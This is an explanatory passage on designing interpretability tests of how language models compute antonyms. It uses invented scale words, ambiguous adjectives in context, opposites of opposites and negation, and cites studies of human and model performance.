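A newly defined word can't have a stored opposite. The definition should not contain "small", or the model could find the opposite of that word instead. To test for inference, the researcher could define a whole scale, in which stones that hum loudly are "dax", those that hum quietly are "wug", and those in between are "fep". To find the opposite of "dax", the model would have to go from "dax" to loud, from loud to quiet, and from quiet to "wug". Including "fep" prevents it from succeeding just by naming the other new word. If features for quietness appeared while the model worked out the answer, replacing them with features for medium loudness should change the answer to "fep".

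Ambiguous words test whether the model uses context. In the Brown Corpus, "light" appears with "dark" in five sentences and with "heavy" in only one, so simple association would favour "dark". Paradis and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Gregory Murphy and Jane Andrew in which people did adjust to context, giving different opposites for 14 adjectives when the adjectives came with a noun.

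Word order matters too, because in "a light suitcase" the representation at "light" can't reflect a noun that comes later. If "suitcase" comes first, the model can resolve the sense at "light" itself. The researcher should also check how likely "heavy" is without a request for an opposite, since suitcases are often heavy.

Asking a model for the opposite of the opposite of a word is most informative when the pairing is not mutual. Most people give "slow" as the opposite of "rapid", but the usual opposite of "slow" is "fast", so two successive lookups starting from "rapid" should produce "fast". The answer "rapid" is harder to interpret, because the model could have cancelled the two opposites or just copied the word. Tracing the computation could help by showing whether the model represents "slow" as an intermediate step and whether suppressing it changes the answer.

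A model could have a general operation for finding antonyms and still get this prompt wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that Llama 3 (3B) failed on 20–100% of two-step questions, depending on the task, even when it could do each step separately. The failure rate on four of the tasks was 49% for GPT-4o but 18% for o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers. A test of the model's internal steps should therefore require an immediate answer.

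Negation separates gradable opposites from complementary ones, because soup that is not hot may still be warm, while an animal that is not alive is dead. A model that represents a scale should give "warm" or "lukewarm" some probability after "not hot", and should be much more certain of "dead" after "not alive". A model that relies on word pairs would show less difference between the two cases. Researchers would have to compare many pairs of both kinds, because "cold" is a reasonable continuation after "not hot", and "warm" may be likely only because the sentence is about soup.
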